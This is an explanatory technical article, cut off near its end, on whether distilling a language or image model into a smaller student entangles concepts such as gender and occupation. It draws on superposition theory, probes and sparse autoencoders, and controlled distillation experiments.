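# Does distilling a model into a smaller one entangle concepts that the larger model kept apart?

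## What distillation does, and what it means for concepts to become entangled

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and the aim is usually a model that costs less to run and fits on cheaper hardware. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Those customers are using a student, regardless of what tests the company ran on the teacher.

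A student model can nearly match its teacher's accuracy and still differ from it internally. Because a smaller network has less capacity, it may merge concepts that the larger one kept separate. For example, it might merge gender with occupation, or harmful topics with harmful requests, so that it can no longer process one without affecting the other. Researchers call such concepts entangled. There is little direct evidence on whether distillation causes entanglement.

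### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

The standard recipe comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and then converts the logits z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution. Hinton and his co-authors gave the example of a good classifier that is shown a photograph of a BMW. It gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but still a far larger one than it gives "carrot". The ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers contain information about how the teacher generalizes, which the label "BMW" alone does not provide.

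Suppose the teacher's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 8, 2 and −2. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005, which is hardly different from the label. At T = 4 they are 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06, and the resemblance between cars and trucks is plain to see. The student computes its own probabilities q at the same temperature, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

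KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

A student with logits 8, 0 and 0 gives garbage trucks and carrots the same low probability. Its divergence from the teacher is 0.003 at T = 1 and 0.027 at T = 4, about nine times as much. At the ordinary temperature of T = 1, merging two improbable answers therefore adds almost nothing to a student's divergence.

Where the correct labels are available, the usual loss mixes them in:

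loss = cross-entropy with the true label + λ · T² · KL(p‖q)

The cross-entropy term uses the student's probabilities at T = 1, and λ sets how much weight the teacher gets relative to the labels. The factor T² compensates for the gradients from the softened targets, which shrink as 1/T². Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between teacher and labels. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels than on the teacher.

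Their experiments on handwritten digits offer evidence both for and against entanglement. A large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. Training the smaller network to match the large network's probabilities at T = 20 as well reduced its errors to 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After a correction to a single bias term, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had conveyed what a 3 looks like. Soft targets can therefore transmit a distinction that is absent from the student's training images. But when they shrank the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher or lower ones. They took this as a strong sign that a student much too small for its teacher's knowledge can gain from ignoring the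 very low logits, and thus giving up some of the finer distinctions.

### Probabilities, text or activations

A language model is a classifier over its vocabulary, applied again for each new token (a word or piece of a word), so the same loss applies at each position. The teacher's output probabilities are one of three things a student can imitate. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also describes training on text the teacher has written and training on the teacher's activations, the numbers inside its hidden layers. Teacher and student layers often differ in size, so matching activations requires an extra learned map between them. Only activation matching directly constrains the student's hidden layers. The other two methods constrain its outputs, so the student can still arrange its concepts differently from the teacher.

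For today's language models, whether the smaller model learns from the larger one's output distributions or from its sampled text depends mostly on access. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many closed models do not expose their logits, so outsiders have only sampled text. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude in this way. Companies also commonly use text to distill their own models. For example, the small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, learned to reproduce its written answers and the reasoning steps before them. A text token carries less information than a distribution because it shows only the token chosen, not the relative probabilities of the alternatives.

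Developers who have the teacher's logits increasingly use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. In *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, Zhang (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the systems whose makers report using it. Zhang treats activation matching mainly as a research extension. Having the student write the training text may matter less than the method's popularity suggests. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for on-policy training in final accuracy or forgetting, though neither measure would show whether concepts had merged.

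Distillation doesn't always produce a smaller model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging more than ten specialist teachers, in areas such as mathematics and coding, into a single model, and *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) includes students larger than their teachers. An argument that the student lacks room for the teacher's concepts applies only when the student is smaller than its teacher.

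Distilled models also differ in their starting points. Some students begin from random weights, as the digit networks did. Others are existing small models fine-tuned on a teacher's output. The DeepSeek-R1 students were Qwen and Llama models that other companies had already trained, so any entanglement in them may predate the distillation. *Ministral 3* (2026), from the French company Mistral, describes an intermediate case. Mistral took a model of 24 billion parameters, removed layers, projected the activations onto fewer dimensions, and trained what remained to match the original's probabilities. Repeating the process produced students of 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters, whose activation vectors have 5,120, 4,096 and 3,072 entries. In this work, the KL term alone did better than any mixture with the ordinary next-token loss. A different teacher, Mistral Medium 3, supplied the probabilities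 for instruction tuning, so any comparison between the finished chat model and its teacher has to specify which teacher.

### Features, and the tools for finding them

A hidden layer turns each input into a list of activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The number of dimensions is the layer's width. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French", and researchers usually assume that each feature has a direction in the space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the activation vector as h = f_1 w_1 + … + f_d w_d, where w_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is its strength on this input. The assumption is a simplification, and a concept with many possible values may need more than one direction.

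A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one named concept from a model's activations. To build one for gender, a researcher collects sentences labelled by gender, records the activations, fits one weight per dimension, and tests the probe on new sentences. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it, so Shi and colleagues place probe results near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature. Claims near the top require altering the feature and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

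A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then name each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. The directions match human concepts only loosely. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generally needed about ten directions to capture a single concept as well as the SAE allowed. Shi's survey also cites a result in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

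Superposition means storing more features in a layer than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot then all be perpendicular, so some overlap, and a readout of one feature picks up a false signal, called interference, from overlapping features active on the same input. This interference is tolerable if few features are active at once. Researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, but such neurons also appear when perpendicular feature directions do not line up with the neurons. A narrower student has fewer dimensions for the features it keeps, which is the main theoretical reason to expect distillation to entangle concepts.

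### Three senses of entanglement

People use "entangled" for at least three conditions. Take a model that completes sentences about nurses and engineers.

In the geometric sense, gender and occupation are entangled if their directions overlap. A gender probe might then lean towards "female" on a sentence about a nurse whose gender isn't stated. In the causal sense, which is the strict sense of the term, they are entangled if changing the gender feature inside the model while holding everything else fixed changes how the model processes occupation. In the behavioural sense, they are entangled if the model's output about one depends on the other. For example, replacing "he" with "she" in the prompt makes "nurse" more probable.

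Three hypothetical networks show that each condition can hold on its own. In all three, g is +1 for female and −1 for male, o is +1 for nurse and −1 for engineer, and the network computes a "nurse score" from its activations.

- Network A stores gender along (1, 0) and occupation along (0.6, 0.8). The directions overlap, but the next layer computes the nurse score from the second coordinate only, to which gender contributes nothing.
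- Network B stores occupation and two copies of gender, g and g′, along three perpendicular directions. Its nurse score is o + 0.5g − 0.5g′. On ordinary text the copies agree and cancel; an edit to g alone upsets the balance.
- Network C stores gender, occupation and the literal pronoun s (+1 for "she", −1 for "he") along perpendicular directions. Its nurse score is o + 0.5s, so the pronoun matters and the gender feature does not.

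| Network | Overlap of gender and occupation directions | Change in nurse score after flipping g inside the network | Change in nurse score after replacing "he" with "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary training could produce something like Network B. Training a model to give even-handed answers could leave an association in place and add a correction that hides it, and the model would then pass a test that checks only its outputs. Behavioural dependence can also occur without entanglement. Most nurses are women, so a model that gives "nurse" a higher probability after "she" may represent the two concepts separately and have learned a true fact about how they are related.

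In real models, concepts that look separate cannot always be controlled separately. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and ran them through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Judged by correlation, most SAE features responded to just one of the four concepts. The team then set the best feature for each concept to five times its maximum value and measured the effects on that concept and the others. For one common type of SAE on Gemma, the average effect on the intended concept was only about a quarter of the summed effects on unrelated ones. The features did not interact, though, since the effect of pushing two at once was almost exactly the sum of the effects of pushing each alone. The sentences came from an artificial grammar and covered only four concepts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to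 ordinary text. Even so, when testing a student, finding that each feature seems to respond to one concept cannot establish that the concepts are independent.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim under test is that distilling a model into a smaller student creates new entanglements. This would mean that changing one concept inside the student alters how it treats another, that the same change in the teacher does not, and that distillation caused the difference. Three other explanations can account for much the same observations.

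An entanglement found in a student may already have been in the teacher. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* that image classifiers can pick up traits from a teacher that nobody set out to transfer. They trained a teacher on images with altered colours, and it gave the same answer to an image and its recoloured version 92.5% of the time. A small network trained without a teacher did so 71.3% of the time. A student of the same design, trained to match the teacher's probabilities, reached 82.1%, although its own training included no recoloured images. Students' scores were considerably lower when the teacher had not had the colour training. In the same paper, an otherwise fair student acquired bias from an unfair teacher. A gender association in a student is therefore weak evidence that distillation entangles concepts, unless the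 same test shows no such association in the teacher.

The student may also know less than the teacher. *Ministral 3* reports that on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the 24-billion-parameter teacher scores 79.3 and the smallest student 59.2, while on the science questions of ARC-Challenge the drop is only from 91.6 to 85.5. Such a student tends to lose facts about particular people and things. Asked about a woman physicist it doesn't have information about, it may default to "he", where the teacher would have recalled the individual. Judging by its outputs alone, the student seems to have merged gender and occupation, but the two concepts may be as separate in the student as in the teacher.

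Small size alone could also be enough to entangle concepts. If an equally small model trained on ordinary text without a teacher entangles the same concepts, then imitation added no entanglement. Fang and colleagues make a related distinction between a teacher that gives bad targets and a student too constrained to learn good ones. Separating the effects of size and imitation requires comparing small models trained with and without a teacher but otherwise alike, and published benchmark tables rarely include that comparison. Mistral compares its distilled models with Qwen and Gemma models of similar size, but those differ in data and design, and according to Zhang, the smaller Qwen3 chat models are also distilled.

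## Separating the effect of size from the effect of the teacher

A distilled student is smaller than its teacher and is also trained to imitate it, so comparing the two models cannot show which difference caused a new entanglement.

### Four models

An experiment that can settle the question needs four models:

- the teacher
- a small model trained without a teacher, with the student's design and data
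- the distilled student
- a student as large as the teacher, trained by the same distillation method

Let E be any measure of entanglement, such as the change in a model's nurse score when a researcher flips the gender feature inside it. Then

E(student) − E(teacher) = [E(small model) − E(teacher)] + [E(student) − E(small model)]

The first bracket is the size effect and the second is the teacher effect. The identity always holds because E(small model) cancels. In the invented scores below, the student exceeds the teacher by 0.25 in every case, but the contributions of the two effects are very different.

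| Invented case | Teacher | Small model | Student | Size effect | Teacher effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly size | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Mostly imitation | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Imitation helps | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

In the last row, distillation has reduced entanglement, even though the student still looks much worse than its teacher.

The student as large as the teacher shows whether imitation entangles concepts even when the student has no less capacity. If it scores 0.12 in the "mostly imitation" case, imitation adds only 0.02 at full size, and most of the 0.23 arises only when a small model imitates a large one. If it scores 0.33, imitation entangles concepts at any size.

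### Seeds, data and the right small model

Training the same model twice from different random seeds gives different scores. Suppose the scores above vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.04. With three runs of each model, the standard error of a difference is 0.04 × √(2/3), or about 0.033, so a teacher effect of 0.03 could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 30 runs of each.

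Real teacher effects can be that small. Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, tested distillation between ResNet image classifiers. The only statistically significant gains in accuracy were 0.19 and 0.21 percentage points, and the smallest students showed no gain distinguishable from zero. Adapting the networks' first layers to small images raised accuracy by 5.5 to 7.2 points. If the small model compared with the student differs from it in even one design detail, that difference could therefore affect the results more than the teacher does.

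The amount of data matters too. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as their training data grow, and they confirm this on a partly synthetic benchmark. If the small model trained without a teacher sees less data than the student, it may rely more on shortcuts, and the difference will look like an effect of distillation.

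The small model's training method can even reverse the sign of the teacher effect. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds in the training images appear over water, so the background is a spurious cue that usually predicts the answer but fails for a duck on grass. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

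The teacher, a 50-layer network trained to minimize the loss on the worst group, reached 90.8%. An 18-layer student that gave equal weight to the labels and the teacher's probabilities reached 67.9%, 22.9 points lower. Other 18-layer models were trained without a teacher, some by ordinary training and some by the method used for the teacher.

| Small model used for comparison | Its accuracy | Size effect | Teacher effect |
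|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.8% | −57.0 | +34.1 |
| Teacher's method | 81.1% | −9.7 | −13.2 |

The second row is the better comparison because the small model in the first row differs from the teacher in training method as well as size, so its "size effect" includes the effect of the training method. The second row is still imperfect, since the teacher's method uses labels for the background that the student never received.

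When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities alone, it reached 84.9%, and the teacher effect in the second row became +3.8. Much of the apparent harm from distillation therefore came from the ordinary labels mixed into the loss. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) lists five studies, including Lee and Lee's, as showing that distillation harms minority groups. In Lee and Lee's study, at least, the harm depends on the loss and the choice of small model.

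### Three of the four models at scale

In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) trained teachers, distilled students and small models without teachers across a much wider range of settings. They used two families of language model (BERT and T5) and two of image model (ResNet and ViT), each in five sizes. They tested nine training methods, eight of which aim to reduce reliance on spurious correlations, on four datasets, and ran every experiment with three seeds.

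The main measure is the spurious gap, which is accuracy on ordinary test examples minus accuracy on examples where relying on the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In one of the language tasks, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models tend to answer yes when the two sentences share many words, so the hard test set includes pairs that share many words but for which the correct answer is no.

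The gap between performance on ordinary and hard examples was generally wider for students than for their teachers. On average, the teachers scored 5.1 points higher than the students on ordinary examples and 7.3 points higher on hard ones, so the students' gap was 2.2 points wider. The paper's table lists this difference as 12.7, which is inconsistent with the paper's definition of the gap, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

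Distilled students also had wider gaps than small models trained alone, which suggests a teacher effect. On the text datasets, however, the gap widened because distillation raised accuracy on the ordinary examples, while accuracy on the hard examples stayed within about a point of the small model's. A student can show this pattern without relying on the shortcut more than the small model does. The image datasets provide stronger evidence, because distilled students usually did worse than the small models on the hard examples, by as much as 7.5 points.

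The image results also cover students as large as their teachers. Distillation lowered scores on the hard examples by an average of 0.6 points over those five pairings, compared with 2.8 points over the ten pairings with a smaller student. Distillation may therefore do most of its harm when the student is much smaller than its teacher, and one of the three remedies Cheng and colleagues propose is to distil through models of intermediate size. But the pattern is tentative, because a single teacher size accounts for more than half of the total loss among the smaller students.

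A larger teacher did not reliably produce a better student. For the smallest student under ordinary training, the spurious gap was 6.5 with a medium-sized teacher and 8.1 with the next size up. The small model trained alone is the same in both cases, so by the identity the whole 1.6-point increase comes from the teacher effect. With only three seeds, a change of that size could be noise.

Some students correctly answered hard examples that their teachers got wrong, so they did not simply keep their teachers' errors and add more. Any two imperfect models will sometimes disagree this way, but Cheng and colleagues think the students may also have learned useful patterns that their teachers lacked.

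### Mismatches that size cannot explain

Researchers first attributed such differences to the student's limited capacity. Cho and Hariharan (2019) concluded in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* that distillation cannot succeed when the student is too small to mimic its teacher. But Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that students often fail to match even teachers of the same size and design.

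In one experiment by Stanton and colleagues, a 20-layer student gave the same answer as a teacher with the same architecture on only 79% of the student's training images. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised this to 83%. A perfect match was possible, since the student could have had the teacher's weights. When they started the student 37.5% of the way from random weights to the teacher's, agreement rose to nearly 100%, but when they started it 25% of the way, training settled on a worse solution. They concluded that the main obstacle was optimization, meaning that training failed to find a solution the network could represent. On an easy digit task, though, agreement exceeded 99%.

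More recently, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) proved in *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* that, in some simple models, distillation reaches a good student faster than ordinary training does. They attribute distillation's benefits to this speed rather than to a better final model. Their result is compatible with the earlier finding, because a student may learn faster from a teacher than from labels and still stop well short of copying the teacher. Together, the two findings suggest that a teacher effect could depend on when training stops.

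The mismatches also tend to exaggerate the teacher's confidence or uncertainty. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared students' and teachers' confidence on individual examples in more than 20 settings. Where the teacher was unsure, students were often even less sure. In most of the language settings, students were also more confident than the teacher where the teacher was already confident. Students the same size as their teachers showed the same exaggeration, although it was absent in some language settings where the teacher and student had different architectures.

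Nagarajan and colleagues traced this to gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. In linear regression, after training time t, the weights along a direction with eigenvalue λ (a measure of how much the data vary that way) have reached a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of their final value. A student trained for time s on that model's outputs reaches only

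(1 − e^(−λs)) · (1 − e^(−λt))

The teacher learns incompletely, which shrinks the student's targets, and the student then shrinks them again because its own learning is incomplete. Together, these two steps shrink weak directions far more than strong ones.

An invented example shows how this could entangle concepts. A model predicts occupation from two inputs, occupation itself and gender, which have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. The correct weights are 1 on occupation and 0 on gender. The data vary most along the direction in which gender and occupation follow the stereotype (variance λ = 1.8) and least along the direction in which they go against it, as with male nurses and female engineers (λ = 0.2). If training has recovered a fraction a of the correct weights along the first direction and a fraction b along the second, the weight on gender is (a − b)/2 and the weight on occupation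 is (a + b)/2.

| Model, all of equal size | a | b | Weight on gender | Weight on occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, t = 2 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Student, s = 2 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| No teacher, stopped at the student's a | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

The student puts about 0.08 more weight on gender than the model trained without a teacher, and size does not contribute to the difference. The teacher already uses gender, so distillation has strengthened an existing entanglement rather than created one. The result also depends on stopping training early. A student trained for long enough would end up with the teacher's weights, and if the teacher had also trained for long enough, neither would use gender.

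Nagarajan and colleagues saw the same pull towards strong directions in small neural networks trained on digits. The pull can help, as it did when they deliberately mislabelled some images. The student ignored the wrong labels more thoroughly than its teacher had, and its accuracy was about 3% higher. The pull is more likely to do harm when the teacher has not fully learned its own training data.

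Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, added stricter controls. They trained more than 4,000 models, with ten runs per condition and the same starting weights and data order across conditions. One control had no teacher, and another had a dummy teacher that gave every class the same probability. The dummy teacher often produced the most accurate model. Part of a measured teacher effect may therefore come from softer targets alone, and a dummy teacher is an easy way to check.

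Where students did become more like their real teachers, agreement increased most on the teachers' mistakes. For small language models trained on Shakespeare, distillation raised agreement by up to 10 points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 where it was right. Some of this difference is probably a ceiling effect, since models trained on the same text already agree on many of the right answers.

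Mason-Williams and colleagues then varied the student's width from 10% to 100% of the teacher's. As width increased, the gain in the student's agreement with the teacher grew more than fivefold on wrong answers and about 2.4 times on right answers. If entanglements pass from teacher to student as other errors do, a wider student is more likely to pick them up, even though it has more room to keep concepts apart.

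### When a shortcut is an entanglement

Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest pattern that fits their data, can also make a student depart from its teacher. Suppose a teacher recognizes birds by their shape, and every waterbird in the student's training images appears over water. A student that looks only at the background can match the teacher's outputs on all of those images.

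*What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) tested distillation on strings of bits. The teacher learned a hard rule for labelling each string, and the students' training data also contained an easy rule that gave the same labels. As the share of examples with the easy rule rose, students took longer to learn the hard one. When every example contained the easy rule, students never learned the hard one, although their teacher used only the hard rule. Teacher and students were the same size, so limited capacity was not the reason. But Wu and colleagues trained no comparable model without a teacher, and ordinary labels would also have fit both rules, so the teacher may not be the reason either.

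Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, ran a similar test with students smaller than their teachers. The task was to tell five kinds of bird apart, and each image had a handwritten digit pasted into the corner. The digit matched the species in training but was random in testing. One teacher scored 97.2% on the test images. A student trained to match its outputs scored 45.6%, down from 90.8% when the images had no digits. Another student with the same architecture and data, trained to match both the teacher's outputs and the relevant part of its activations, scored 86.4%. The small network therefore had the capacity to recognize the birds, but training it only to match outputs was not enough to make it do so.

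These students are plainly more biased than their teachers. Whether they have entangled two concepts depends on how they arrive at their answers. Imagine three students that all mislabel a duck on grass:

- One never learned to recognize birds and goes by the background alone. It knows less than its teacher, and it has no concept of a bird to entangle with anything.
- Another represents bird and background separately and adds them together in its last layer. Editing the background feature changes its verdict on the bird, so the two are entangled in the causal sense, but only at the final step. Retraining that layer could separate them.
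- In the remaining student, editing the background feature alters the bird feature itself. The concepts have merged earlier in the network, and a new last layer might not separate them.

All three have the same spurious gap, so we cannot tell them apart from Cheng and colleagues' accuracy results. Lee and Lee cite earlier work in which retraining only the last layer removed much of a classifier's reliance on shortcuts, which fits the student that adds bird and background together at the end. But when they gave a student its teacher's last layer and trained the earlier layers to match the teacher's activations, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 71.4%. Giving extra weight to training images that an ordinary small model had misclassified raised it to 87.5%, so part of the problem was evidently in the earlier layers.

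Chormai and colleagues also plotted their models' activations. The teacher's activations grouped the images by bird, while the activations of the student trained on outputs alone grouped them mainly by digit. That student may have learned little about birds, although its 45.6% accuracy is well above the 20% expected from guessing. A linear probe trained to identify the species from the student's activations could help settle this. If the probe fails, the student probably never learned the birds. If it succeeds, the next step is to change the digit in the image and keep the bird the same. A change in the probe's prediction would suggest that how the student represents the bird depends on the digit, and editing the digit feature inside the network would test that directly.

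## Predicting from the student's width which features must share space

A developer chooses a student's width before training it, so if width determined which features had to overlap, the developer could predict new entanglements and test for those first. The theory of superposition helps estimate how much the average overlap grows as a layer narrows, and it predicts that correlated features are the ones that merge when space runs out. It is much less helpful for predicting whether a particular student will merge two concepts or lose one of them.

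### Five features in two dimensions

Most of this theory builds on a toy model from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The input x is a list of feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild it with the same weights:

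x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b is a list of learned offsets. Each column of W is one feature's direction, so WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of directions. Its off-diagonal entries are the interference. Training minimizes the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance.

Elhage and his co-authors gave the network five features of differing importance and only two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five in a pentagon.

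Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of cos 72° = 0.31, and all other pairs have cos 144° = −0.81. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative offset can also remove small positive interference. Suppose every direction has squared length 1.447 and every offset is −0.447. An input containing only feature 1, at full strength, then produces an output of 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others, which is correct. But an input containing features 1 and 3, both at full strength, produces an output of 0.45 for feature 2, whose direction lies between theirs, and 0 for every other feature, including 1 and 3.

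Such collisions matter less when features are sparse, because fewer inputs activate several features at once. Two or more of the five features are active on 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity, but on only 8% at 90%. More important features get space first. Elhage and colleagues found that as sparsity and importance changed, a feature switched abruptly between having its own dimension, sharing one and not being represented. They also cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

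Capacity also depends on how later layers read the features. Shi and colleagues analyze two features stored in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

### When correlated features collapse

The five features above occur independently of one another, but gender and occupation do not. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on correlated features, which were always active together but varied independently in strength. Networks with enough room gave these features perpendicular directions. With less room, they placed the features side by side, and with even less, they merged them into a single direction.

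One experiment put three correlated pairs into two dimensions and varied how often each pair was active.

| Share of inputs on which a given pair is active | Pairs that merged |
|---|---|
| Up to about 5% | None |
| About 5–15% | One |
| About 15–20% | Two |
| About 25–50% | All three |

When features a and b merge, the student keeps their sum, (a + b)/√2, and loses their difference, (a − b)/√2. If a is +1 for female and −1 for male, and b is +1 for nurse and −1 for engineer, the sum measures how strongly a person fits one stereotype or the other. A male nurse and a female engineer both score zero, so only the lost difference could distinguish them.

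The same work also gives a reason to expect gender and occupation to stay separate as the student gets narrower. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and only features from different sets overlapped much. A slightly too narrow student should therefore overlap features that rarely appear together before it merges those that often do. However, pairs merged most readily when they were active often, and gender is relevant to a large share of sentences about people.

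### Merging two features by hand

The smallest case of merging needs only a few lines of algebra. Let a and b each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a positive correlation r. A two-dimensional teacher stores both exactly. A student with one linear dimension has to compress them into a single number, and the best choice is the direction along which the pair varies most, which is their sum. The best estimate of each feature from that sum is

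â = b̂ = (a + b)/2

The error on a is (a − b)/2, which has variance (1 − r)/2. The error on b has the same variance, so the total is 1 − r.

The student could instead store only a and estimate b as ra, which gives no error on a and an error of 1 − r² on b. This error equals (1 − r)(1 + r), so for r between 0 and 1 it is larger than the merging error of 1 − r. At r = 0.6, the error is 0.64 for storing one feature and 0.40 for merging.

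| Model, at r = 0.6 | Total error | Change in the readouts of a and b when a rises by 1 | Change in the readouts of a and b when b rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional teacher | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Student that merges a and b | 0.40 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Student that keeps only a | 0.64 | 1 and 0.6 | 0 and 0 |

The student that keeps only a has lost b rather than merged it with a, yet changing a moves its readout of b more than it does in the merged student. A researcher who changes only a could easily mistake lost knowledge for entanglement. Changing b as well distinguishes the two, because this has no effect on the student that dropped b.

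This contrast is less clear when the concepts differ in importance. If errors on a are weighted four times as heavily as errors on b, the best one-dimensional code still mixes the two, but unevenly. Raising a by 1 moves the readout of b by 0.62, while raising b by 1 moves the readout of a by only 0.16, so the readout of the less important concept mostly reflects the more important one.

*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) proves a related theorem about students that learn a yes-or-no classification from a teacher's labels. A low-capacity student can learn only the part of the teacher's knowledge that lies within the subspace it can represent. In the two-feature case, the merged student can represent only the sum of a and b. If the teacher's output depends on a alone, the student's best approximation depends half on a and half on b, so the student gains a dependence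 on b that the teacher never had.

This calculation shows why merging features can be the best use of too little space, but real students are never that short of space. A language model has thousands of dimensions and could give gender and occupation a dimension each by leaving less room for a rarer feature. The calculation also scores the student on how well it reconstructs both features, whereas a student trained on the teacher's outputs needs only the distinctions that affect those outputs.

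### How overlap grows as width shrinks

For a layer with many features, geometry sets a minimum on the average overlap. If ν directions of length 1 share m dimensions, and ν is larger than m, the largest overlap between any two is at least

κ = √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

When there are far more features than dimensions, this is close to √(1/m), and well-spread directions have a mean squared overlap of about 1/m. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses this to explain why a language model's loss falls as the model widens. The table applies the paper's rule to a few widths. The two largest are those of the largest and smallest students that Mistral distilled, and the two smallest are from an experiment described below.

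| Width m | Mean squared overlap, 1/m | Typical overlap, √(1/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| 3,072 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| 1,024 | 0.0010 | 0.031 |
| 128 | 0.0078 | 0.088 |

Going from 1,024 to 128 dimensions multiplies the mean squared overlap by 8 and the typical overlap by 2.8. From the widest of Mistral's students to the narrowest, the typical overlap rises by less than a third, so the rule predicts only a mild effect for distillation as companies practise it.

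Even at width 128, the typical overlap is far below the 0.31 between neighbours in the pentagon. If gender and occupation overlapped by 0.5 in a narrow student, lack of space alone could not explain it. There would have to be another cause, such as their correlation in the training text. The 1/m rule describes the average pair of features and does not predict which pairs overlap.

In the toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained, common features came close to the ideal, nearly perpendicular arrangement, while rarer ones overlapped more. A network of width m could keep roughly m²/2 features well separated, which is about 524,000 at width 1,024 and about 8,200 at width 128. A teacher of width 1,024 would have ample room for 30,000 features, but a student of width 128 would have to crowd most of them together, starting with the rarest.

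Whether the student stores the rare features depends on its training as well as its width. In what Liu and colleagues call weak superposition, a network represents the most frequent features cleanly and omits the rest. In strong superposition, it represents all of them with some overlap. They could move a toy network of fixed width from one regime to the other by changing weight decay, a training setting that normally pulls weights towards zero. Compared with its teacher, a student has fewer features if it is in weak superposition and more interference if it is in strong superposition.

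Liu and colleagues concluded that language models are in strong superposition. They examined models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and measured overlaps in the output layer, which has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as m to the power −0.91, close to the theoretical value of −1. But these directions represent tokens, and a concept such as gender is spread over many tokens and computed in earlier layers. Liu and colleagues also did not compare students with their teachers.

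### A minimum width for students

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, apply superposition directly to distillation. They argue that a student of width d can hold at most d · g(α) of its teacher's features, where α is the average sparsity and

g(α) = 1 / ((1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α)))

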